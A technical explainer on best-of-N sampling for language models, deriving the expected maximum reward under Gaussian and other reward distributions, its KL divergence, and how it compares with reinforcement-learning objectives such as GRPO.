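# Best-of-N sampling and the expected maximum reward: when a Gaussian approximation works

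## What best-of-N sampling does

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same question, a second model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is a form of test-time compute, meaning extra computation when answering rather than during training. The average score of the returned answer is the expected maximum of N random draws, which for large N depends almost entirely on the model's few best answers. If the upper end of the score distribution resembles that of a Gaussian (the bell curve), a small sample is enough to predict the average score at large N, and the same prediction can guide training. Whether real scores meet this condition has to be tested.

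### The procedure

A prompt is the text a user gives to a language model, and a completion is one full response to it. The model writes a completion piece by piece, picking each piece at random according to learned probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different completions. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over completions, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

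A reward model takes a prompt and a completion and returns a number, the reward. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, require only that, for a given prompt, completions with higher rewards be preferable to those with lower rewards. The reward may measure human preference, or correctness in mathematics and programming. Preference reward models learn from comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and trained a model so that the difference between the summaries' rewards predicted the log odds of the human choice.

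Take a prompt that asks why the sky is blue, and let N be 4.

1. The policy writes four completions, each independently of the others.
2. The reward model scores them 1.2, −0.4, 2.7 and 0.9.
3. The system returns the third completion and discards the rest.

The four rewards average 1.1, which is the best available estimate of what a single completion would have scored. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) estimates the result for any smaller N by averaging the maximum over every subset of that size. Here the maxima of the six pairs average 1.9, those of the four triples average about 2.33, and the maximum of the full set is 2.7. The second completion therefore adds 0.8 to the expected score, the third about 0.43 and the fourth about 0.38, though each takes as much compute as the first.

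Because the completions are independent, a server can generate them in parallel. The user still waits for the slowest one, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, and some completions may have to queue on a busy server.

### Origins and present use

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N mainly to measure how far one can optimize an automatic score before human readers stop agreeing with it. Picking the top-scoring summary out of N is a very simple way to optimize the score. It needs no training, and it gives the same result under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order. They took N as high as 2,048.

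Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used best-of-N sampling in a finished system, *WebGPT*. They trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, then sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time, and to answers written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

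Best-of-N sampling has since become common in programming. All Hands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (2025) describes running a coding agent five times on each task and letting a trained critic choose among the attempts. The share of real software issues the agent resolved rose from 60.6% to 66.4%. OpenAI's Codex Cloud can also run one task several times in parallel, according to *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), but the selection may follow the user's own criteria instead of a reward model's score. Wang and Ying apply best-of-N to image generators, with up to 128 images per prompt.

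### The distribution of the highest reward

Fix one prompt and one policy. Each completion then has a random reward R, and F(t) denotes the probability that a single completion scores t or less. F is the reward distribution for that prompt. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, define the value of a budget N as

V_N = E[max(R_1, …, R_N)],

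where R_1 to R_N are independent draws from F. V_1 is the ordinary average reward.

The distribution of the maximum follows in one step. The highest of N rewards is at most t exactly when every one of them is at most t. Each has probability F(t) of that, and the draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(max ≤ t) = F(t)^N.

Suppose a tenth of completions score above some threshold t, so that F(t) = 0.9. The probability that the best of 4 completions fails to exceed t is 0.9^4, or about 66%. For the best of 64, it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%.

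It helps to replace each reward by its quantile u = F(R), the share of completions that score no higher. A completion at quantile 0.8 beats 80% of what the policy would write for that prompt, which is why Jacobson and colleagues read the quantile as a win rate. When F is continuous, the quantile of a single random completion is uniform between 0 and 1: every position in the ranking is equally likely. Putting u in place of F(t) shows that the winner's quantile is at most u with probability u^N. Differentiating gives its density,

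N u^(N−1),

and integrating u against that density gives its average, N/(N+1). The formulas are standard facts about order statistics, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) builds its analysis of best-of-N on the same density.

| N | Average quantile of the winner | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.941 | 15% |
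| 64 | 0.985 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92% |

As N grows, the winners quickly concentrate in the upper tail of the distribution. At N = 16, the winner comes from the lower half only about once in 65,000 prompts. At N = 64, which Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) single out in *Whether or Where?*, about half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile.

To get back from quantiles to rewards, let Q(u) be the reward at quantile u. Then

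V_N = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

V_N is thus a weighted average of the whole reward distribution, with weights set by N. The weights are equal at N = 1 and concentrate near u = 1 as N grows, so for large N, V_N depends almost entirely on the upper tail. How quickly V_N rises depends on the shape of that tail (for a Gaussian, roughly with the square root of log N). V_N is generally not the reward at the best sample's average quantile, N/(N+1), because Q is generally nonlinear and the average of a nonlinear function usually differs from its value at the average point.

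The rule F(t)^N still holds when rewards can tie, as with a program that either passes its tests or fails, but the quantile is no longer uniform. Jacobson and colleagues note that pass/fail rewards need a calculation from the discrete distribution instead.

### Reward, quality and averages over prompts

V_N is the winner's expected score, and a high score does not guarantee a good answer. The reward model only estimates true quality, such as whether a proof is correct. Gui and colleagues define Q(u) as the average true quality of completions at score quantile u. Averaging Q(u) with the same density N u^(N−1) gives the winner's expected true quality, which their paper writes as V_N, the symbol used here for expected reward. Expected reward never falls as N grows, because adding draws cannot lower the maximum, but true quality can fall if the most extreme scores come from the reward model's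 errors.

Each prompt has its own F, so a developer who wants one number for a whole system computes V_N for each prompt and averages the results. Pooling the rewards from all prompts and taking the expected maximum of N draws from the pool gives a different number. Suppose one prompt has rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another has rewards spread evenly between 10 and 11. At N = 4, their values of V_N are 0.8 and 10.8, which average 5.8. Four draws from the pooled rewards have an expected maximum of about 10.0, because nearly every set of four includes a draw from the second prompt, whereas a user with the first prompt never receives a response with a reward above 1.

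As Jacobson and colleagues stress, a preference reward model's raw scores are not comparable across prompts, because the model learns only which of two completions for the same prompt is better. Rewards pooled across prompts can look Gaussian even when no single prompt's rewards do, and the reverse can also happen. A claim that "rewards are Gaussian" is therefore relevant to V_N only if it describes the distribution for one prompt.

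### How reinforcement learning raises the average reward

Best-of-N leaves the policy as it is. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that high-reward completions become more likely in the first place. The usual objective, in the form that Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, give it, is the average reward of one completion minus a penalty:

average over prompts of ( E[R] − β · KL ).

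KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps completions similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

Computing E[R] exactly during training is infeasible because it would require evaluating every possible completion. Policy-gradient methods instead estimate the direction of improvement from samples. The policy generates some completions, and the training step adjusts its parameters to raise or lower the log probability of each in proportion to a weight called the advantage. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward itself. Subtracting a baseline, such as the expected reward for that prompt, makes the update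 much less noisy without changing its average direction.

Older methods trained a second large network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops that network. For each prompt, the policy generates a rollout group of m completions, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. With the four completions from the earlier example, the average is 1.1 and the advantages are 0.1, −1.5, 1.6 and −0.2. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 1.10, which gives 0.09, −1.36, 1.45 and −0.18. (Li and colleagues reserve the name GRPO for the version without the division and call the version with it GRPO-Z.) The update then makes the third completion more likely and the second less likely, and barely changes the probabilities of the other two. A clipping rule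 limits how far one update can shift the probabilities, and GRPO adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss.

Shao and colleagues sampled 64 completions per question. Accuracy with one answer per problem rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

### Why average reward is the wrong target for best-of-N

Training on a rollout group differs from best-of-N sampling, although both score many completions for one prompt. Wang and Ying point out that the group only supplies a baseline, and that training still raises the reward of a single sampled completion. In the example, GRPO pushes down the completion that scored −0.4 almost as hard as it pushes up the one that scored 2.7, whereas best-of-4 would have discarded the low-scoring one.

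Average reward and expected maximum reward can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy always scores 1, and another scores 5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average (1 versus 0.5), but with N = 16 the second has the higher expected maximum (about 4.1 versus 1). A training method that maximizes average reward would select the first policy, even for a product that always uses best-of-16 sampling.

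A model that scores higher on single samples can fall behind under best-of-N sampling. Wang and Ying compared an image generator with a version of it trained by a GRPO-style method, using difficult prompts that specified several objects in set numbers and arrangements. With one image per prompt, the trained version scored 0.235 and the original 0.180. By 32 images the original had caught up, and at 128 it led by 0.685 to 0.666. Training had improved typical images but degraded the rare excellent ones. On prompts for images containing written text, however, the trained models kept a shrinking lead, and on human-preference scores their lead hardly changed with N. Nakano and colleagues had earlier found a milder form of this effect in language models. With reinforcement learning alone, their largest model won 58% of comparisons against the version trained only to imitate human demonstrations,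 but reinforcement learning brought no significant benefit when combined with best-of-N.

The obvious remedy is to train on V_N itself, putting it in place of E[R] in the objective and keeping the KL penalty. The direct way to do this is to sample at least N completions for every training prompt. A deployed system needs N completions only for the prompt it is answering, but training needs them for a great many prompts. Shao and colleagues trained on about 144,000 questions, so one pass takes 9.2 million completions at 64 per question and would take 147 million at N = 1,024. Many groups (the sets of completions sampled for one question) are also smaller than 64. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a case with 8 completions per question, in which a hard question produces no correct answer. Every reward in the group is then zero, so every advantage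 is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

Li and colleagues therefore start from a training budget m far below the deployment budget N. They must estimate V_N from only m rewards, although the maximum of N rewards usually exceeds every reward in that sample. This requires some assumption about the shape of the upper tail.

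## How the largest of N Gaussian rewards grows with N

The simplest assumption is that the rewards for one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution, which has only two parameters, its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Estimates of μ and σ are then enough to predict V_N at any N, even when N is far larger than the number of rewards used to estimate them.

### From mean and spread to the expected maximum

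Write each reward as R_i = μ + σZ_i, where Z_i is a draw from the standard Gaussian, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying by a positive σ and adding μ leaves the order of the draws unchanged, so the largest Z produces the largest reward. Taking averages gives

V_N = μ + σ c_N, where c_N = E[max(Z_1, …, Z_N)].

The constant c_N depends only on N, so the same table of values works for every prompt, policy and reward model. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online comparison of ways to compute c_N, gives the example of five draws from a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. In this example, c_5 is 1.163, so the expected maximum is 10 + 2 × 1.163, or about 12.33.

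Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is at most z, and let φ(z) be its density. By the rule for maxima, the largest of N draws is at most z with probability Φ(z)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging z over that density gives

c_N = ∫ z · N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz,

with the integral running over all real z.

When N = 2, the larger draw equals the average of the two draws plus half the gap between them. For standard Gaussian draws, the average has mean 0 and the gap has mean 2/√π, so c_2 = 1/√π, or about 0.564. No simple formula covers every N, but a computer can evaluate the integral quickly. The last column of the table below shows how much c_N rises when N doubles.

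| N | c_N | Gain from doubling N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.564 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.394 |
| 8 | 1.424 | 0.342 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.329 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 0.304 |
| 32 | 2.070 | 0.274 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 0.251 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.238 |
| 128 | 2.595 | 0.232 |
| 256 | 2.827 | 0.217 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 3.852 | 0.167 |

(For N up to 200, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists c_N to ten decimal places.)

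### Why c_N is at most √(2 log N)

We can show how slowly c_N must grow with a short argument that uses the moment-generating function, the average of exp(sZ) for a chosen number s. For a standard Gaussian Z, this average equals exp(s²/2). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same argument in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* to bound what a developer can gain from a limited set of human comparisons. All logarithms here are natural.

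1. Pick any s > 0. The exponential function curves upward, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponential (Jensen's inequality). Hence exp(s c_N) ≤ E[exp(s · max Z_i)].
2. The quantity exp(s · max Z_i) is one of the N positive numbers exp(sZ_1), …, exp(sZ_N), so it is no larger than their sum.
3. Each of those N numbers has average exp(s²/2). Therefore exp(s c_N) ≤ N exp(s²/2).
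4. Taking logarithms and dividing by s gives c_N ≤ (log N)/s + s/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N).

So c_N ≤ √(2 log N), and V_N ≤ μ + σ√(2 log N). Most of the gap comes from the first step, because unusually high maxima pull the average of the exponential well above the exponential of the average. The bound is 39% too high at N = 10, 21% too high at N = 100 and 11% too high at N = 10,000. The ratio of c_N to √(2 log N) approaches 1 as N grows, so c_N grows in proportion to √(log N) for large N. For small N, DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, derive tighter, explicit upper and lower bounds on the mean that hold from sample sizes as small as 7.

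The proof does not require the rewards to be independent. It also works for any sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning one whose moment-generating function is no larger than a Gaussian's. All bounded rewards are sub-Gaussian for a suitable σ. For other distributions, the expected maximum can grow at quite different rates, which the next section covers.

### The Gumbel limit

The bound does not show where the maximum typically falls. For that, count how many of the N draws exceed a level z. The expected number is N(1 − Φ(z)), and for large z the tail probability 1 − Φ(z) is close to φ(z)/z. The maximum tends to lie near the level that one draw is expected to exceed, where Nφ(z)/z = 1. Taking logarithms turns this into

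z² = 2 log N − 2 log z − log 2π.

Substituting the rough answer z = √(2 log N) on the right gives z² ≈ 2 log N − log log N − log 4π. The square root of that is approximately

a_N = √(2 log N) − (log log N + log 4π) / (2√(2 log N)).

This is the location constant. The scale constant comes from how fast the tail thins out. Near a_N, moving up by about 1/z cuts the tail probability by a factor of e, and so the natural unit of distance is

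b_N = 1/√(2 log N).

The expected number of draws above a_N + x b_N is then about e^(−x), so each draw exceeds that level with probability of about e^(−x)/N. All N draws stay below it with probability (1 − e^(−x)/N)^N, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as N grows. That limit is the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Its mean is Euler's constant, 0.5772, which suggests the approximation

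c_N ≈ a_N + 0.5772 b_N.

At N = 100, a_N is 2.366 and b_N is 0.330, and the approximation gives 2.556 against the exact 2.508.

The winner's reward also becomes more predictable as N grows, though only gradually, because the scale constant shrinks. Multiplying the scale constant by 1.283, the standard deviation of a standard Gumbel variable, gives a standard deviation of 0.42σ for the winner's reward at N = 100, compared with σ for a single completion. A formula fitted to exact values in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.43σ at N = 100 and 0.35σ at N = 1,000.

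Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett studied this limit in 1928 and remarked that Gaussian maxima approach it "with extreme slowness". Lei, Ma and Tian (2025) prove in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* that, with the constants above, the largest gap between the true probability and the Gumbel probability shrinks like (log log N)²/(16e log N). Better constants improve the rate to 1/log N, and Peter Hall proved in 1979 that no choice of constants gives a faster rate.

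Convergence at a rate of 1/log N is slow. Gasull, Jolis and Utzet (2013), in *On the norming constants for normal maxima*, computed the largest gap for several sets of constants. With the constants Hall analysed, the gap is about 0.053 at N = 1,000 and still 0.015 at N = 10 billion. The constants Gasull, Jolis and Utzet propose, which put the location at the exact Gaussian quantile Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), reduce the gap to 0.015 with N only 1,000.

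Lei and colleagues find that the leading correction to the Gumbel approximation of the mean is negative, so the approximation overestimates the mean. Its error is 0.049 at N = 100, 0.030 at N = 1,000 and 0.021 at N = 10,000.

### Which approximation to use

Another family of formulas starts from the winner's quantile. The winner's average quantile is N/(N+1), but the reward at that quantile is too low an estimate of c_N, because the Gaussian quantile function bends upward in the upper tail. At N = 100 it is 2.330, well short of 2.508. Gunnar Blom's 1958 formula moves the quantile up a little to compensate:

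c_N ≈ Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25)).

At N = 100 this gives 2.499. Gustav Elfving's version replaces 0.375 with π/8 (about 0.393) and, correspondingly, 0.25 with 1 − π/4 (about 0.215). According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Blom's formula is the more accurate below about N = 48 and Elfving's above it. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoid the quantile function altogether with

c_N ≈ (0.2069 log log N + 0.942)⁴,

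which they fitted for N from 2 to 100 million.

| Method | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 1.539 | 2.508 | 3.852 |
| √(2 log N) | 2.146 | 3.035 | 4.292 |
| Gumbel mean | 1.631 | 2.556 | 3.873 |
| Blom | 1.547 | 2.499 | 3.836 |
| Elfving | 1.559 | 2.509 | 3.843 |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | 1.543 | 2.504 | 3.857 |

In practice there is little reason to use anything but the exact value. A program can compute and store c_N once for each N it needs, then multiply it by σ and add μ for each prompt. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* recommends this approach but warns that the statistical package it uses for the integration has a bug above N = 2,000, so values for larger N need a second check. Where a closed formula is more convenient, the one from Balakrishnan and colleagues stays within 0.01 of the exact value at every N in the earlier table from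 2 upward. That error is negligible next to the uncertainty in σ when it is estimated from a handful of completions. The bound √(2 log N) and the Gumbel constants are better suited to reasoning about growth than to forecasting rewards. With σ = 1, the bound overstates the expected maximum reward at N = 100 by more than half a point.

Over a modest range of N, c_N can also be approximated by a straight line in log N. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits the line 0.659 + 0.396 log N to the exact values from N = 2 to N = 300, and it accounts for 98.9% of their variance. Extended to N = 10,000, the line predicts 4.30 instead of 3.85. A nearly straight plot over a modest range is therefore compatible with Gaussian rewards, but extrapolating it would overestimate the expected maximum at larger N.

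### What doubling N buys

The slope of √(2 log N) with respect to log N is 1/√(2 log N), which equals b_N. Doubling N adds log 2, or 0.693, to log N, so it raises the expected reward by about 0.693σ/√(2 log N). At N = 100 this is 0.228σ, close to the exact increase of 0.238σ.

Each doubling of N raises the expected maximum by less than the one before, but this gain shrinks slowly. Going from 1 completion to 2 adds 0.564σ, going from 64 to 128 adds 0.251σ, and going from 10,000 to 20,000 still adds 0.167σ. The gain per additional completion falls much faster, from 0.564σ in the first of these steps to about 0.000017σ in the last, because the last step requires 10,000 more completions.

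Each additional σ of expected gain requires multiplying N by a larger factor than the last. Ten completions give an expected gain of 1.54σ over a single completion. Reaching 2.54σ takes about 110 completions, 3.54σ about 2,900, and 4.54σ about 200,000, so N grows by successive factors of about 11, 27, and 70. Even 10 billion completions would give an expected gain of only 6.45σ.

### Why spread can matter more than the mean

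In V_N = μ + σ c_N, raising the mean by δ raises V_N by δ, while raising the standard deviation by δ raises V_N by c_N δ. Since c_3 is 0.846 and c_4 is 1.029, increasing the standard deviation raises V_N more than increasing the mean by the same amount when N is at least 4. At N = 100, it raises V_N about 2.5 times as much.

A policy with a lower average reward can therefore be the better one to deploy. Suppose policy A has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5, and policy B has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. B's larger spread adds 0.3c_N to its expected maximum relative to A's, which outweighs its 0.5 lower mean when c_N > 1.667, first at N = 13. At N = 64, the expected maximum is 2.38 for B and 2.17 for A. Wang and Ying's image generators showed such a crossover, although their scores need not be Gaussian.

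Both V_N and σ are defined for a single prompt. Averaging V_N over prompts gives the average μ plus c_N times the average σ. Replacing the average σ with the standard deviation of rewards pooled across prompts would overstate the benefit, because the pooled value also includes differences between prompts.

### How far best-of-N moves the policy

Best-of-N doesn't change the model's parameters, but the completions it returns follow a new distribution. Researchers use the KL divergence of this distribution from the original policy to compare best-of-N with trained policies on the same scale. The derivation of this KL divergence requires a continuous reward distribution, so that ties have probability zero, but the rewards don't have to be Gaussian.

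A single completion's quantile u has density 1 between 0 and 1, and the winner's quantile has density Nu^(N−1). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a completion at quantile u by Nu^(N−1). At N = 100, completions in roughly the top 4.5% become more likely and all others become less likely, and even the very best becomes at most 100 times as likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winners:

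KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log(N u^(N−1)) du
= log N + (N−1) ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log u du
= log N − (N−1)/N.

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/N. At N = 100, the KL divergence is 4.605 − 0.99 = 3.615. For large N it is close to log N − 1, so each doubling of N adds about 0.69. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same formula by converting the rewards into exponential random variables, which shows that the KL divergence doesn't depend on the shape of the reward distribution.

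For language models, which produce discrete text, the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* and give an example where the formula is far too high. A model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, and one has a higher reward. As N grows, best-of-N returns the higher-reward output almost every time, which at most doubles its probability. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.693, while the formula gives 3.615 at N = 100 and keeps rising with N.

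The formula overstates the KL divergence when the same output is likely to appear more than once among the N samples. Beirami and colleagues show that the overstatement is at most 2N(N−1)δ if no completion has a probability above δ, and they offer an estimator based on the selected completion's probability under the original model. Any particular long essay or program usually has a tiny probability, so the formula is nearly exact for these, but it can be far off for one-word answers. Tied rewards cause a similar overstatement. If the reward is pass/fail and half of all completions pass, selection can at most double the probability of each passing completion, however many distinct ones there are.

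### The most reward that a given KL divergence can buy

Best-of-N is one way to spend a given amount of KL divergence, and it is natural to compare it with the best possible way. The proof of the limit resembles the earlier bound on c_N. For any function f of a completion, a standard inequality from information theory states that

E_new[f] ≤ KL + log E_old[exp(f)],

where the averages are over the new and old policies. Put f = s(R − μ). For Gaussian rewards the last term equals s²σ²/2. Dividing by s shows that the gain in average reward is at most KL/s + sσ²/2, and the best choice of s gives

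gain ≤ σ√(2 KL).

Mroueh proves this for any sub-Gaussian reward, where σ is the constant in the sub-Gaussian condition, and concludes that no better algorithm can exceed the limit, though a reward with a different tail under the original policy could. Substituting the best-of-N formula for the KL divergence gives c_N ≤ √(2(log N − (N−1)/N)), which is tighter than √(2 log N). At N = 100, the bound is 2.69 instead of 3.03. It still holds for discrete text, where the formula can overstate the KL divergence, because an overstatement only makes the bound looser.

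For Gaussian rewards, the policy that optimizes the KL-penalized training objective reaches the limit exactly. This policy multiplies each completion's original probability by exp(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. The reweighting raises the mean reward by σ²/β and keeps the distribution Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain σ²/β equals σ√(2 KL). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) confirms this result from a more general formula. Best-of-N sampling from a model trained to this optimum would still add the full σ c_N, because the standard deviation is unchanged.

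| N | KL divergence | Limit on the gain | Best-of-N gain | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 94% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 4.05σ | 3.85σ | 95% |

Best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy because part of its KL divergence comes from narrowing the reward distribution. At N = 100, the ideal policy's rewards average 2.69σ above the old mean and keep the original standard deviation of σ. The rewards of the samples selected by best-of-100 average 2.51σ above the old mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.43σ.

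The best-of-N distribution and the reweighted policy are similar enough that one can stand in for the other in rough calculations. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, approximate best-of-N by the reweighted policy with β = σ/a_N, where a_N is the extreme-value location constant. They allow for a mixture of Gaussians, using the spread and sample count of the dominant component. This choice of β shifts the Gaussian up by σ a_N. A larger N therefore acts like a weaker KL penalty, but the penalty weakens very slowly, with β falling from 0.42σ at N = 100 to 0.27σ at N = 10,000.

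Measurements on real models also show that best-of-N gets close to the highest reward achievable at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated this limit for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely, by reweighting samples from the original model, without assuming Gaussian rewards. With N up to 10,000, best-of-N was on or near the limit throughout. The common training methods GRPO, PPO and DPO fell substantially below it, even after an extensive search over their settings. However, this comparison doesn't account for the computation needed to answer each prompt. Getting close to the limit at the highest KL divergences took nearly 10,000 completions per prompt, while a trained model needs one.

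## How other reward distributions change the growth

The formula V_N = μ + σ c_N holds for Gaussian rewards. With other distributions, the expected maximum can level off, grow like log N, or grow like a power of N, even if the mean and standard deviation are the same.

### Uniform, exponential and power-law rewards

Suppose a system has scored N completions and draws one more. The new completion carries the maximum past a threshold t exactly when the first N all score t or less and the new one scores above t. This has probability F(t)^N (1 − F(t)), and adding up over all thresholds gives the expected gain:

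V_{N+1} − V_N = ∫ F(t)^N (1 − F(t)) dt = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) Q′(u) du.

Here Q′(u) is the slope of the quantile function, which is large where rewards are sparse. Gui and colleagues prove the same identity for true quality. The factor u^N (1 − u) peaks at u = N/(N+1), so the gain depends mainly on how widely spaced the rewards are near that quantile.

For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, Q(u) = u, so V_N is the winner's average quantile, N/(N+1). Each doubling of N roughly halves the gap to the maximum reward. Other bounded rewards can approach their maximum at different rates. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies a model whose numerical answers are Gaussian with standard deviation s. The reward is minus the squared distance from the correct answer, so it is not Gaussian even though the answers are. If the answers centre on the correct value, the expected gap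 to the maximum reward of 0 is about πs²/N² for large N. If they centre one standard deviation away, the gap is about e times as large but still shrinks in proportion to 1/N².

An exponential reward with mean 1 exceeds t with probability e^(−t). Its quantile function is −log(1 − u), with slope 1/(1 − u), which cancels the factor (1 − u) in the integral. The gain from one more completion is therefore exactly 1/(N+1), and

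V_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N ≈ log N + 0.577.

At large N, every doubling adds about 0.693, however many completions came before.

A power-law reward exceeds t with probability t^(−a), for t of at least 1. The quantile function is (1 − u)^(−1/a), and the integral for V_N has a closed form in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to non-integers:

V_N = Γ(N+1) Γ(1 − 1/a) / Γ(N + 1 − 1/a) ≈ Γ(1 − 1/a) N^(1/a).

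With a = 3, V_N rises from 1.5 at N = 1 to 6.29 at N = 100 and 29.2 at N = 10,000. Doubling N multiplies the expected maximum by about 1.26, so each doubling adds more than the last. If a is 1 or less, the average reward is infinite even at N = 1.

### The three types of limit

These examples represent the three possible types of limit for a maximum. Suppose the maximum is shifted and rescaled by amounts that may depend on N. If the result converges in distribution to a limit that is not a single point, then by the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem that limit must be a Weibull, a Gumbel or a Fréchet distribution.

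The earlier derivation of the Gumbel limit extends to all three types. If the expected number of completions above a level approaches k as N grows, the probability that none exceeds it approaches e^(−k).

- For the uniform reward, the level 1 − y/N has y completions above it on average. The limit is e^(−y), which belongs to the Weibull type.
- For the exponential reward, the level log N + x has e^(−x) completions above it, which gives the Gumbel limit exp(−e^(−x)).
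- For the power law, the level xN^(1/a) has x^(−a) completions above it, which gives the Fréchet limit exp(−x^(−a)).

Halder and Pehlevan list a test for each type, where f is the density of the rewards. A distribution is of the Fréchet type if t f(t)/(1 − F(t)) approaches a positive constant as t grows. The Weibull test replaces the first t with the distance from t to the highest possible reward. For the Gumbel type, the slope of (1 − F(t))/f(t) must approach zero. Exponential and Gaussian distributions both pass this test, because the ratio is constant for an exponential and close to 1/t for a Gaussian when t is large.

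| Reward | V_N at large N | Effect of doubling N | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/(N+1) | Halves the gap to the top | Weibull |
| Standard Gaussian | about √(2 log N) | Adds a slowly shrinking amount | Gumbel |
| Exponential, mean 1 | about log N + 0.577 | Adds 0.693 | Gumbel |
| Power law, exponent a | about Γ(1 − 1/a) N^(1/a) | Multiplies by 2^(1/a) | Fréchet |

A Gumbel limit is weak evidence that rewards are Gaussian. Even the lognormal distribution (the exponential of a Gaussian) has one, although its expected maximum grows faster than any power of log N. The limit describes the shape of the fluctuations in the maximum but gives little information about how the expected maximum grows with N. The standard deviation of the maximum also shrinks slowly with N for Gaussian rewards, but stays near 1.28 for exponential ones.

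### Equal mean and variance, different maxima

For a fair comparison, each distribution is shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The table also includes a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is symmetric and bell-shaped like a Gaussian but has power-law tails with exponent 3.

| Distribution | N = 2 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.58 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
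| Gaussian | 0.56 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Exponential | 0.50 | 4.19 | 8.79 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.48 | 3.62 | 17.37 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 0.35 | 5.53 | 31.96 |
| Highest possible | 0.58 | 7.02 | 70.71 |

At N = 2, the uniform distribution has the highest expected maximum of the five and the power law the lowest. By N = 10,000, the order of all five has reversed. The Student-t is still below the exponential at N = 100 and overtakes it just before N = 300. Measurements at small N can therefore mislead about which distribution will have the higher expected maximum at large N.

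The last row comes from a bound that holds for every distribution with a finite variance. Because the winner's density N u^(N−1) averages 1 over the unit interval,

V_N − μ = ∫₀¹ (Q(u) − μ)(N u^(N−1) − 1) du.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this integral to the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The first is σ and the second is (N−1)/√(2N−1), so

V_N ≤ μ + σ(N−1)/√(2N−1).

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists this bound among the inaccurate upper bounds for Gaussian draws. It is loose for them because it must also hold for distributions with much longer tails. There is no useful lower bound. A pass/fail reward that passes 99.99% of the time, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, never exceeds 0.01, however large N is. For a given mean and variance, V_100 can therefore be anywhere from barely above 0 to 7.02.

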